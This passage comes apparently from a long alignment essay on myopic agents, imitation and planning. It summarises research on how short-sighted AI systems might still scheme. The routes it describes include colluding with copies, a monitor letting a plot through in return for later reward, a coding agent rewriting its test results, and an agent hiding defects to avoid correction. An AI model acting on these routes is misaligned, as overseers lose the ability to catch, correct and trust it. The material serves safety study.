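The largest copy reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It was still weaker than Stockfish, the program it was trained to imitate. Against other programs on the same site, the copy was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2713, a gap at which the usual formula predicts that the weaker player will score about one point in twelve. Nearly doubling the network's size, from 136 to 270 million parameters, added only 40 points in the tournament. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that a perfect copy was still out of reach and that better designs might help more than larger networks.

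Some of the copy's weaknesses come from what its training data left out. Stockfish doesn't give an ordinary score once it finds a forced checkmate, so the researchers recorded every such position as a 100% chance of winning. A checkmate in two moves counts the same as one in ten, so a player that always picks the highest score has no reason to choose the quicker one. The network also receives almost none of the game's history. A game is a draw if a position occurs three times, but the board doesn't show whether a position has occurred before. The researchers had to add a workaround. A player that scores its moves afresh each turn could keep putting off a checkmate that a player already committed to it would carry out.

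The network may have learned some look-ahead of its own, as Leela's did, but its playing strength can't settle this.

### Copying a skill and copying how it grows

Stockfish does not get stronger during a game, but many experts learn as they work. An imitator can copy this learning to a small extent. If some experts in the training data received 3 for the six-step job once and then refused it, an imitator that sees past payments can learn to do the same.

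The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that this extends to learning over months or years. One of his examples is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. It searches through possible moves before it plays, and after each game it adjusts its network to the results. Copying how AlphaZero plays at one stage of its training is easy. Byrnes proposed a test of the harder task, copying how it learns. AlphaZero would be trained to a rating of 2500. Another network would get a full record of that progress, be frozen so that training could no longer change it, and have to continue the improvement up to 3500. Byrnes was confident that it would fail. His opponent thought it could succeed if it had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero would have needed.

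AlphaZero improves over millions of steps by changing its weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that the frozen copy cannot reproduce the effect of those changes with fixed weights.

In the comments, a reader objected that a language model can write notes to itself and read them later, so it doesn't have to do all its learning in a single pass. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a language model whose training data contains nothing about linear algebra is given several textbooks on the subject. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, he argues, and the model has a limited number of layers in which to build one idea on another. It starts again with the same weights each time it produces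 a word, so its notes only give it more text to read. A human student's brain changes over the weeks, so pages that once looked like nonsense gradually become readable.

The reader replied that the last layer's results can return to the first layer as written words. A model might learn to write out new ideas in a form that its early layers can process quickly, especially if developers trained it by reinforcement learning. The reader also doubted that much useful work requires a new field of ideas, because models already learn so much in training. Nobody seems to have tried the linear algebra experiment. The achievements of current chatbots don't settle the question either, because developers train them by reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

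This disagreement matters for proposals to use predictors safely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests telling a predictor that a researcher has started a project and asking what someone would observe a year later. The answer should include the results of a year's learning. If Byrnes is right, the predictor would have trouble producing those results, and a copy of Bob would run out of ideas long before its million years were up.

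Developers could add a separate method of learning, but then the system is no longer just an imitator. Byrnes imagines a program that learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts, then keeps learning by trying to raise its score. It would soon stop being kind to them. A common precaution is to penalise a system for straying too far from what the imitator would do. However, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when the imitator predicts a trusted person's behaviour. Cohen and Hutter's case for the safety of imitation therefore doesn't apply to systems that developers train further for reward.

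### Whether training would find a pure imitator

Even if a capable pure imitator could exist, training might never produce one. Richard Ngo asked Hubinger why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't adopt HCH's long-term goals. The system has to do HCH's long-term planning anyway, so adopting those goals seems more natural than adopting the goal of matching HCH's answers.

Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a system with some other goal. In his plan, developers would use tools for inspecting networks early on, before the network was capable of deception, to guide it towards pure imitation. They would then use a training method that kept it there. He guessed that the inspection tools would be the hardest part. He also thought short-sightedness was a more natural goal than "obey humans", because people already know how to build short-sighted optimizers,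 though not very capable ones.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* is more optimistic. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue that prediction is the easiest objective they know of to get a system to adopt, because it is so simple. A pure predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer to predict better, unless it was predicting an agent that would. But the researchers don't claim to know that language models are pure predictors, and they list other possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that maximizes its long-run accuracy and a deceptive agent that seeks power.

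One informal analysis tried to compare the simplicity of such systems in bits. It treats a trained network as a short computer program and assumes that training picks at random among the programs that fit the data perfectly. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance, so a program 20 bits shorter is about a million times as likely. A program needs fewer bits to refer to an idea it uses often. Each reference to an idea takes about 10 bits if one in 1,000 of the program's references is to that idea, and about 20 bits if one in a million is.

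On these assumptions, imitation takes little extra machinery. A network that has learned from a large body of text already needs a component that predicts how people respond, because much of that text is by or about people. To imitate someone, the program only has to give this component the details of the person and the situation, and output its prediction. In the analysis, short-sighted imitators were usually simpler than the alternatives.

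The two leading candidates were not equally good. One simply predicts the human. The other predicts what the training data would contain, which gives the right answers in training but can go badly wrong elsewhere. An imitator that is slightly inaccurate also has to store corrections for its mistakes. If it finds a compact way to store them, that amounts to adding a new program, which could be one of the dangerous ones. The writer was confident that the assumptions don't hold for current networks, and offered the method as more useful than the results. (The writer also worried that a deceptive program becomes easier for future networks to refer to once someone has described it online, and so moved the detailed comparison to a document that simple web crawlers wouldn't find.)

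The analysis also distinguishes a short-sighted imitator from a far-sighted agent when both contain far-sighted reasoning, based on how each chooses between candidates for its final output. A system counts as myopic if all those choices are short-sighted, even if it contains a model of a human comparing ten-year plans. This works only if the candidates are clearly separate from the other information in the network, and in a real network they may not be.

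Cohen and Hutter also give an argument that would hold even if training had no preference for simplicity. Suppose a network contains a part that predicts what a human would do, and a separate agent that behaves well during training for its own purposes. During training, the agent only has to approve the other part's answers, which requires no intelligence. Training should therefore gradually remove the agent or put its part of the network to better use. The outcome is less clear if the agent does the predicting itself, because its planning would then improve the score.

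### Which imitators plan

The table applies the five definitions of planning to three of these imitators. The HCH column assumes a system that works as Hubinger hoped.

| Definition of planning | Plain imitator of the six-step job | Network trained on Stockfish's estimates | Ideal imitator of HCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with a world model | No | Compares moves, but need not predict positions | Probably, to predict HCH's answer |
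| Changes course when the outcome is devalued | No | Only if someone changes how it uses the scores | Yes, if the question mentions the change |
| Designed to rank plans by long-term success | No | Ranks single moves this way | No, designed to match HCH |
| Reliably reaches a distant result | Yes, while the job stays the same | Often | Yes, if people act on its answers |
| Runs on habits taught by others | Yes | Yes, by a program | Partly |

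The plain imitator plans only under the broadest definitions. It learned from someone else how to reach the sixth step and does so reliably, but it responds only to the number of steps it has taken.

The chess network is harder to classify because small details of its design matter. It scores each possible move and picks the best, as a search one move deep would, but it doesn't have to work out what position each move leads to. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to score positions instead of moves. A program using one of these applies the rules of chess to find the position after each legal move, then compares the scores. That meets the search definition, though only one step ahead. With either kind of network, an owner who wants the program to lose can have it play the move with the worst score, without retraining. This wouldn't be possible with a network that only copied Stockfish's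 moves.

Cohen's definition for regulators depends on what a system's designers meant it to do. It excludes the HCH imitator because the imitator's designers would rank its answers by how closely they match HCH's, and Cohen would exempt pure imitators of humans in any case. The imitator probably does plan under the search definition, because HCH can answer too wide a range of questions for the imitator to store the answers in advance. The theorem of Richens and colleagues could show at most that the imitator contains a world model.

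If we judge planning by its results, the HCH imitator is a planner, as Yudkowsky holds. Hubinger can agree, because he denies only that the system wants any of those distant results.

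## How an agent that values only the present can still serve distant ends

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes several situations in which an agent with a γ of exactly zero would not press the button that gives a reward of +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. The argument from delayed payoff implies that such an agent should always press it. Xu and Hubinger use not pressing the button as a stand-in for deception, so each situation is a way that myopia can fail as a safeguard.

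### Agents that reason alike

In a long line of button agents, one for each episode, each agent cares only about its own reward and knows that the others run the same program. An agent can't change what its predecessor did. But if its reasoning leads it to press, the same reasoning probably led its predecessor to press, so it should expect +1 from the button and −10 from its predecessor's press, a total of −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, so it should expect 0. Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning superrationality. An agent that uses it refrains, which benefits its successor even though the agent gives the successor's reward no weight.

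The agents don't have to be perfect copies. If the predecessor makes the same choice with probability p, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10p and refraining has an expected value of −10(1 − p), so refraining is better whenever p is above 0.55. At p = 0.6, for example, the agent expects −5 from pressing and −4 from refraining.

This calculation treats the agent's choice as evidence about a choice that someone else has already made. Causal decision theory instead compares only what each option would cause. Pressing adds 1 whatever the predecessor did, so a causal agent presses. Two agents with γ = 0 can therefore treat the button differently.

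The reasoning also fails if every agent knows its place in the line. The first agent has no predecessor, so it presses. The second can work this out, so it gains nothing by refraining, and the same is true of every agent after it.

Xu and Hubinger apply this to deception, but are unsure what would take the place of the reward. One candidate is the system's own existence, because training might have changed the system a great deal if an earlier version had misbehaved openly. Another is release, which is unlikely in any one episode but could be worth a vast amount to the system.

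### Not knowing which agent it is

In a second version of the button, pressing takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, including the one that presses if it is past that step. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses. An agent that assigns probability q to being past step 1,000 expects to gain 1 − 10q by pressing, so it refrains when q is above 10%. If it thinks it is equally likely to be at any step of the run, it refrains when the run has at least 1,112 steps. It doesn't need superrationality to refrain, because it might be one of the agents that lose 10.

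Xu and Hubinger also give a two-player example based on the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about the present round. The first number in each cell is Alice's reward.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alice defects** | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets −1 either way. Defecting is never worse for her, and the same is true for Bob.

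Now suppose the game swaps their actions half the time, rewarding Alice as if she had made Bob's choice and Bob as if he had made hers. When one cooperates and the other defects, each gets −1 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 0.5.

| With swapping | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Alice defects** | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

Cooperating is now better for Alice whatever Bob does. She gets 1 instead of 0.5 if he cooperates, and 0.5 instead of −1 if he defects. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the chance of a swap is above one third. Xu and Hubinger compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they don't know what place in society they will have.

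The important uncertainty for an AI system is whether it is still in training. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) presents a puzzle in which a system goes through training and then release, but can't tell which stage it is at or remember earlier ones. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run, defecting after release earns 4, and never defecting earns 0.

With one step of each kind, a system that defects with probability d has an expected payoff of d + 4d(1 − d). This is 1 if it always defects, but about 1.56 if d is 5/8. (The post says one third, which is the answer to an older puzzle with different payoffs.) The system therefore does best by sometimes behaving well in training. Its developers would prefer that it always defect, because they would then catch it before release.

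### Paying for its own existence

A third version has two buttons. STOP ends the run and gives the present agent +1. DEFERENCE gives +10 to the previous episode's agent and -1 to the present agent. Since the present agent already exists, STOP seems better for it by 2.

However, the earlier agent may have decided whether to let this one exist by predicting which button it would press. The present agent may itself be that prediction, running as a simulation inside its predecessor. Pressing DEFERENCE then makes its own existence more likely. Xu and Hubinger call this a counterfactual mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger tosses a coin and asks you for money. He says he would have paid you far more if the coin had landed the other way and he had predicted that you would pay now.

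The two payoffs justify deference only if the agent also gets something from existing that it values at more than 1. Without that, existing and deferring, at −1, is worse than not existing, if not existing counts as 0. A released AI system might value existing that much if it has goals it wants to carry out. It could then ask whether it would have been released without a disposition to respect the aims of earlier versions, and defer to those aims if doing so requires giving up little.

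### Rewards that arrive long after the action

A discount factor (γ) of zero gives no weight to the rewards for later actions, but the reward for the present action can still be decided much later. If a record of that action survives, somebody could score it in ten years.

*Fitness-Seekers*, published by Redwood Research in January 2026, raises the possibility that systems that seek reward would respond to such distant incentives because they expect a future AI to take over and reward whichever systems had helped it. It also mentions a suggestion by Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk, that a short-sighted system might believe it is in a simulation run by an AI that has already taken over. Redwood Research calls these ideas speculative and says that a system motivated by them would in effect be a schemer.

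The most concrete case is a monitor, a system that checks the work of another copy of itself. Suppose the monitor gets a reward of 1 for reporting a plot and nothing for letting it through, unless the plotters succeed and reward it afterward. If it puts the chance of that later reward at one in 10,000, the reward must exceed 10,000 for letting the plot through to have the higher expected value. An AI that controls the reward record may be able to offer that much, because a large number is as easy to write as a small one. But a monitor that cares less and less about each extra unit of reward might still prefer the certain 1.

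The monitor also has to believe that the plotters would reward it once they no longer needed it. This is the problem of Parfit's hitchhiker, a man stranded in the desert whom a driver will rescue only if she predicts that he will pay her when they reach town. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing. According to Redwood Research, reinforcement learning should in theory favor agents that don't reward past help. Redwood is not much reassured by this, because the reward would take so few of the plotters' resources that even a slight regard for the helpers could be enough. It suggests deleting the monitor's records as one precaution, so that nobody can later use them to reward it.

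Someone other than a future AI could also provide the reward. In its later post on the risks from such systems, Redwood Research warns that they may take little to satisfy, and that people or other AIs might be able to offer them incentives from outside without breaking into the developer's computers.

There is little evidence yet about how real models would respond. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by researchers at Apollo Research, describes a way to measure reward-seeking by training a model on invented documents that change its beliefs about what its graders like, then checking whether its behavior changes to match. The researchers think current models mostly try to please graders for its own sake, but their results are also consistent with models doing so to achieve something later. To distinguish these explanations, they propose changing a model's beliefs about whether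 the graders have power over its long-term goals. A similar experiment could change a model's beliefs about a distant payer.

Developers sometimes want a system that cares only about rewards that arrive soon to answer questions that will take years to resolve. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (April 2026) proposes a chain of short predictions. For a question about 2036, developers would ask the system now what it will predict in a year, then score that answer against next year's prediction, and so on until the last prediction is scored against the facts. Each prediction is scored after a year, but the chain reaches ten years ahead. The method could fail if the forecasts agreed on an arbitrary number, since every prediction but the last would still score perfectly. Systems that reason alike might settle on the same number without communicating.

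### Short-sighted goals that favor deception

All of these cases assume that the agent wants the reward its trainers give it. An agent whose only goal is "do not press the button" will never press it, and that agent is completely myopic. Any sequence of actions perfectly satisfies a myopic goal that gives each action in the sequence a score of 1 and every other action a score of 0. Knowing that an agent is myopic is therefore never enough to show that it is safe.

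The worrying example in *Open Problems with Myopia* is an agent whose goal is to do well under the training algorithm, meaning to come out of each update unchanged. Such an agent hides its defects at every step, because exposing them would lead to an immediate correction. Xu and Hubinger thought this goal unlikely in practice, because they considered it more complicated than most training objectives and saw no path by which small improvements in performance would lead to it.

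Redwood Research is less confident about a related type of agent, the "influence-seeker", which wants to keep shaping how the AI behaves and will give up reward if necessary. Suppose developers openly offer a reward for misbehaving, catch a reward-seeking model taking it, and train that tendency away. The training might make the model safer, but it could also favor a model that turns down the reward to avoid being replaced. On this account, developers would themselves create pressure towards the harmful goal by repeatedly removing the models whose faults are easy to see.

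### Tampering within a single step

An agent that values only the present needs no unusual reasoning to tamper with its own score if it has access to it. If it wants its overseer's approval now, it has a reason to change the overseer now. Xu and Hubinger give the extreme example of altering the overseer's brain chemistry. A more ordinary example is a coding agent that can write to the file where its test results are stored. If it changes "fail" to "pass" and a program reads the file immediately afterwards, the agent needs only one step and gets its reward immediately.

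An agent can do more this way when more fits into each step. An agent that outputs one word per step can do very little, but one that submits a whole program as a single action could include code that rewrites its score. Tampering with its score is also a much smaller task than seizing power, and the agent doesn't have to keep control for long, because it gives no weight to what happens after the reward arrives.

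### When training rewards influence on later episodes

An agent can also come to favor the future when γ is zero, because something in its training favors doing so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test for this, in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Its reward at each step depends on its current action and its previous one.

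| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ at zero, the researchers wanted the agent to defect, and they counted it as failing if it mostly cooperated. The agent couldn't see its previous action, and its whole policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting.

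An ordinary learning algorithm with a γ of zero almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and at regular intervals replaces the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. In large populations with short intervals between replacements, the agents often learned to cooperate instead. A learner that starts to defect gains 0.5 once and then drops to −0.5, less than the 0 that steady cooperators get. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but the selection procedure could favor agents whose past actions had put them in a position to earn more.

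Krueger and colleagues found a second cause in Q-learning. In their version, the algorithm kept an average of the immediate rewards for each action and usually chose the action with the higher average. Because the agent tended to repeat itself, most acts of cooperation followed cooperation and earned 0, while most defections followed defection and earned −0.5. The average for cooperation could therefore be as high as the average for defection. The agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, and this behavior persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. It happened only when the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and began the game as if it had just cooperated. Otherwise the agent always learned to defect.

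This resembles the superrational agent's reasoning, but the algorithm only averages past rewards, and its past choices happen to be correlated with its present ones.

In another version, the learner had to predict two random quantities that were both zero on average, so its best guess for each was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next step. Ordinary training did not produce such guesses, but population-based training often did. The learner consisted of only two adjustable numbers, so it could not have represented the next step.

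Krueger and colleagues proposed a fix called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next. In both tests, this brought undesirable behavior close to its level under ordinary training. However, agents in groups of 10 with the shortest interval still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

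In a simulated news service, users became more interested in whatever kind of article the system put at the top, and used the service more if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the system's predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among systems that were right more than 60% of the time, it caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. Swapping had no clear effect on this change, perhaps because the copies soon had different users and needed different predictions. The simulation was very crude, and its designers had built in users whose interests change. Still, it shows that the choice of training method can increase the change without anyone altering what the system is scored on.

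A later proposal is to apply the prisoner's dilemma test to language models. The test was designed for learning algorithms, so researchers must first find a way to give a trained model the goal. If they describe the game in a prompt and the model cooperates, it may only be imitating the far-sighted people in its training text. They could instead train the model further on immediate rewards from the game. The proposer would regard cooperation after that as fairly strong evidence of a malign model, but such a model might recognise the test, because the original paper is probably in its training data. One suggestion is to run the test in an invented language, which would leave the model little to imitate.

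### Making the agent ignore its influence

Xu and Hubinger suggest that most of the problems with correlated choice, uncertainty and mugging arise because the agent is too clever, and that designers might give it a "dumb decision theory". Such an agent would defect against its own copies, break bargains with agents that exist at other times and refuse the mugging. It would always think it knows who it is, and it would never build or become an agent that reasons differently.

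Causal decision theory does much of this already. According to Xu and Hubinger, it fails on the last point, because agents that cooperate with their copies get more reward, so a causal agent would change itself into one. An agent with a γ of zero has this reason to change only if the extra reward arrives within the same step. One commenter on the post expected current reinforcement learning to favor defection in such dilemmas anyway, given suitable training environments, but still worried about agents that think they may be in a simulation.

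Another commenter thought it was not enough for an agent to be sure who it is, since it might be sure that it is in a simulation. It would also have to believe that it is on an original planet and that no intelligence arranged for its human creators to exist. The commenter doubted that anyone could control an AI's beliefs so precisely, and guessed that doing so would be about as hard as aligning the AI.

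Under LCDT ("lonely" causal decision theory), an agent assumes that its choice can't affect other agents' decisions or its own later ones. The agent starts with a diagram of causes and effects. Before deciding, it finds every path from its decision to another agent's decision, or to a later decision of its own, and cuts the last link. It replaces that link with a fixed estimate of what it was likely to do. The cuts apply only when it decides, so it can still learn how people actually respond to it.

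Shimi and Hubinger test this on an imitator with a reason to fail on purpose. In a simplified version, the imitator earns 1 point for matching a human's choice in each of nine easy rounds and 100 for matching in the tenth. If the imitator got all nine earlier rounds wrong, the human copies it in the tenth. Otherwise, the human chooses at random between two options. Answering honestly earns 9 + 50 = 59 points on average, while failing the first nine rounds earns 100. A causal agent that counts all ten rounds therefore fails on purpose. An LCDT agent treats its early answers as having no effect on the human's last choice, so it answers honestly. In the puzzle about training and release, it treats its actions as having no influence on the overseer, so it always defects, which is what its developers want.

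LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that an LCDT agent can't ask a person to open a door, because it expects the person to do the same thing whether it asks or not. If a human scores its work, every action looks equally good to it. They therefore see its main use as simulating something else, such as HCH, where the agent only has to produce the right output.

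The effect of LCDT also depends on what the diagram marks as an agent. If it represents a person as a collection of nerve cells, none of which is marked as an agent, LCDT cuts no links and the system is free to deceive that person. If a sensor supplies the reward, LCDT leaves the link to the sensor in place, so the system can do useful work without any reason to manipulate bystanders, but it still has an incentive to tamper with the sensor.

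Critics have objected that an agent that can't count on influencing its own later decisions can't carry out a plan with several steps. Shimi and Hubinger describe a worrying exception. If the agent already expects its later self to work on a paperclip factory, it may start building one now, because the factory can make paperclips without another agent having to act. They also tried a milder rule that lets influence pass through only one other decision. Under that rule, the agent again failed on purpose in the imitation test.

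### Separating the score from the action

LCDT is meant to stop the agent from wanting to influence its overseer. Decoupled approval is meant to make that influence useless by separating the approval from the action the agent carries out. *Open Problems with Myopia* cites a proposal by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues in which overseers give approval when queried about an action.

Suppose an agent can either work honestly, which the overseer scores at 5, or tamper, which the overseer scores at −5. Tampering corrupts the next score, so that it reads 10 whatever the overseer thinks. In ordinary training, tampering gets 10 and honest work gets 5, so training favors tampering. Now suppose the agent carries out one action while the overseer scores another, each chosen by a separate coin toss. A corrupted 10 is then as likely to go to honest work as to tampering. Honest work averages (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5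 and tampering averages (−5 + 10)/2 = 2.5, so training favors honest work. This method would fail if one act of tampering corrupted all later scores.

The description of an action can also manipulate the overseer, who has to learn about the action to judge it and may change their mind because of what they learn. Xu and Hubinger adapt an example from Richard Ngo, in which an agent plans to write a novel full of propaganda for AI. The overseer can't predict what the novel will do without reading the propaganda, but reading it may persuade them to approve the plan. If overseers reject whatever they can't assess, the agent is limited to actions with immediate benefits that are easy to explain.

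### Which routes need a clever agent

Some of these routes require an agent to think about other minds or about why it exists, while others need only trial and error. In the game with swapped actions, for example, a learner that doesn't know actions are swapped would still find that cooperating brings more reward on average. The table covers what trial and error could produce, because a planner could in principle fill a stored lookup table with any of these behaviors.

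| Route | Could trial and error produce it? |
|---|---|
| Agents that reason alike | Occasionally, as the Q-learning runs show |
| Uncertainty about position, or swapped actions | Yes, if the agent meets the penalties during training |
| Deferring in order to exist | Unlikely, as the agent has to reason about its own creation |
| Payment by a future AI | No, because training contains no such payments |
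| A short-sighted goal that favors deception | Yes |
| Tampering within one step | Yes, if the agent tries it by chance and it works |
| Training that favors influence on later episodes | Yes, even in a learner made of two numbers |

These problems also need different fixes. The two-number predictor has no decision theory to change, so its training has to change instead, for example through context swapping. But no arrangement of training episodes can guarantee that a capable system won't work out for itself that someone may reward it later.

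## What an agent that does not plan cannot do

Some useful work needs no planning. If the present input contains everything that the right answer depends on, foresight adds nothing. A program that sorts X-rays into broken and unbroken bones needs only the image. Translating a letter or answering a factual question is similar, provided that the whole translation or answer counts as one step. (Within that step, a network may still look a few words ahead, as the experiments on rhyme showed.)

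A non-planning agent can also use someone else's planning, as the stored chess table does, but only in situations the planner allowed for.

### Where the payment falls

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the +1 for stopping instead of doing the six-step job, so it gets 1 when it could have had 15. An agent with no look-ahead would do the same if it had learned only from immediate rewards, because it would have learned that working gives −1 and stopping gives +1.

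The length of the job does not explain the agent's failure. In the table, the agent's horizon stays at one step, and only the number of losses before the reward changes.

| Losses of 1 before the payment of 20 | Value of the job | What the one-step agent gets | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 19 | 1 | 18 |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | −5 | 1 | 0 |

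The agent forgoes the most value when a single step separates the work from the payment. A longer delay makes the job less valuable, so the agent forgoes less by refusing it. If the job involves 20 or more losses, the agent is right to refuse.

Suppose the job still has six steps, but the same reward of 20 is split so that the agent gets 3 after each of the first five steps and 5 after the last. Each of the first five steps then nets +2, which is better than the 1 for stopping, and the last brings 5. The one-step agent therefore finishes the job and earns the full 15. It still looks only one step ahead and the job is just as long, but each step now brings a reward that the agent takes into account.

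A one-step agent can fail even when the early steps are not unpleasant. Suppose the first five steps bring no reward, and neither does stopping. The agent then has no reason to prefer continuing to stopping. If it picks at random each time, with equal odds, it has a one in 32 chance of reaching the point where the next step brings the payment. With 20 such steps, the chance is about one in a million.

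Much skilled work includes steps that delay visible results but make later work easier. A programmer who spends a day tidying old code before adding a feature has less to show that evening than a colleague who started on the feature straight away.

### Who works out which step mattered

Someone has to set the agent's reward for each step, and that person needs to know how much the step contributes to a result that hasn't happened yet. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In the board game Go, for example, it means working out which moves led to the win.

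In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns which actions lead to later reward by trial and error over many attempts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) points out that if an agent is trained on immediate rewards, the user has to work this out instead. The paper discusses two existing groups of methods, TAMER and COACH, in which a person judges individual actions. The person doesn't have to be able to do the task. For example, someone who can't do a backflip can still teach an agent to do one by rewarding the movements that lead to it.

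However, the agent then learns only what its teacher can recognize as progress, which limits its ingenuity. Leike and colleagues' example of the ingenuity they want to keep is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. A teacher scoring each move as it was played would presumably have given it a low score, and a myopic AlphaGo would have learned not to play it.

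The person paying instalments can just as easily offer too much for a step. If they offer 4 for one that only looks like progress, the agent nets 3 from it and prefers it to the useful steps, which net 2.

Some qualities can't be judged one step at a time. Leike and colleagues imagine an AI that helps write fantasy novels. A reader can correct the spelling and tone of a single paragraph but can't judge the plot or character development from it.

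The user of a myopic agent is also responsible for avoiding long-term harm, because the agent won't. There may be far too many actions for the user to score. When Leike and colleagues were writing, an agent could take weeks of real time to learn an Atari game, so they considered feedback on every action impractical for most purposes.

They still thought that myopic agents might be good enough where people can easily tell which actions deserve credit for a result, and that such agents could serve as parts of more capable systems. But they proposed letting people judge outcomes and leaving the agent to work out how to reach them. They assumed that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Where that is true, a developer who insists on immediate rewards takes on the harder job of working out which actions lead to a good result.

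### "Safe but useless"

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, a page in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, describes a standard agent as one that repeatedly observes the world, models it, forecasts the effects of its options, chooses the option whose effects it values most, and acts. An "advanced nonagent" would be a powerful program that performs only some of these steps. The page warns that such a design can fail because the steps may not be separable in practice, or because removing so many of them leaves the system "safe but useless".

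One of Arbital's hypothetical examples is an AI that only estimates probabilities and never searches for a good course of action. A hard question opens up more lines of thought than the AI can follow, so it has to decide what to think about next. The best choice may be a calculation that is useless on its own and helps only ten calculations later. Choosing it requires planning a sequence of thoughts, much as other tasks require planning a sequence of actions. An AI that can't choose its thoughts by what they lead to may never become very capable, or may do so only after rival designs have overtaken it.

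The comparison is too harsh for many purposes, since the network that copied Stockfish plays very well without built-in search. But a network without built-in search may still learn to look ahead, as the Sokoban network did.

Another of Arbital's examples anticipates this. Designers build a system that only reinforces whatever has brought reward, and after enough training the most successful policies model consequences internally. The system still plans, but in a part that its designers cannot easily see.

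### A planner that stops at N steps

One compromise is to let the agent plan, but only a limited number of steps ahead. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, specifies an agent that learns from experience how its surroundings behave. At every step, it uses this knowledge to construct an imaginary world that ends after N steps, works out the best policy for that world, and takes that policy's first action in the real world. It then starts again with a fresh N steps. Holtman calls the imaginary world counterfactual because its designer deliberately makes it inaccurate. The real world doesn't end after N steps, and the agent goes on acting in it indefinitely.

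An agent that counts rewards only over the next N steps will still take on work of any length if it yields a net gain within those N steps. It won't make investments that take longer to yield one. Suppose building a machine gives a reward of −3 on the first step and +1 on every step after that. With N = 3, the agent counts −3 + 2 = −1 and never builds it, even if the machine would run for years. With N = 5, the agent counts −3 + 4 = +1 and builds it.

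Holtman sees three safety benefits in an agent that plans at most N steps ahead. Overseers can interpret its actions more easily, because it never invests in capabilities that take more than N steps to pay off. Its designers can misspecify its long-term goals without creating immediate danger. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its inability to plan further ahead.

The overseers would still have to watch for investments that pay back quickly. With N = 5, the agent can build one machine, recover the cost and build another. It might end up with a thousand machines without ever planning more than a few steps ahead, the same result a patient person might have planned from the start.

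A cap can also lead an agent into losses it doesn't foresee. For example, a job might bring +2 on each of the first five steps and −50 on the sixth. An agent with N = 5 counts only the first five steps, which total +10, and accepts. If it can leave at any time, this does no harm, because after one step the −50 falls within its five-step limit and it can leave in time. If it can't leave, it finishes with −40. A cap therefore does the least harm where the agent can undo its mistakes within N steps.

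Holtman's agent gives no weight to anything after step N. Adding an estimate of the value of later steps would restore much of the usefulness that this cap removes, but it would also bring back the long-term incentives that the cap is meant to prevent.

### Long tasks without long-term goals

Yudkowsky argued to Hubinger that the most important work is far-sighted no matter which system does it, and this argument also applies to capped planners. Carlsmith's version of the worry is that keeping the world safe may require a "pivotal act" that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. This act might be so large, long and far beyond human ability that only a powerful AI pursuing long-term results could perform it, and that is the kind of AI people fear most.

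Carlsmith partly agrees with this argument but gives it less weight than Yudkowsky does. He argues that a task may need long-term planning without needing an AI that has long-term goals. His example is someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI suggests a plan, then suggests further steps as circumstances change. It cares only about the reward its user gives for each suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the user can recognise a good next step without being able to think of one, the AI's best way to get its reward now is to suggest steps that lead to the billion.

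This is a defense of agents with short-sighted goals, but not of agents that don't plan. To find good steps, the AI in the example has to work out what each one would lead to. Of the five kinds of short sight, it has myopic values but not myopic reasoning.

The example also depends on the user's judgment. Carlsmith notes that if the AI can talk its user into rewarding bad plans, the user gets plans that look good but don't work. He considers this a different failure from getting plans designed to help an AI take over.

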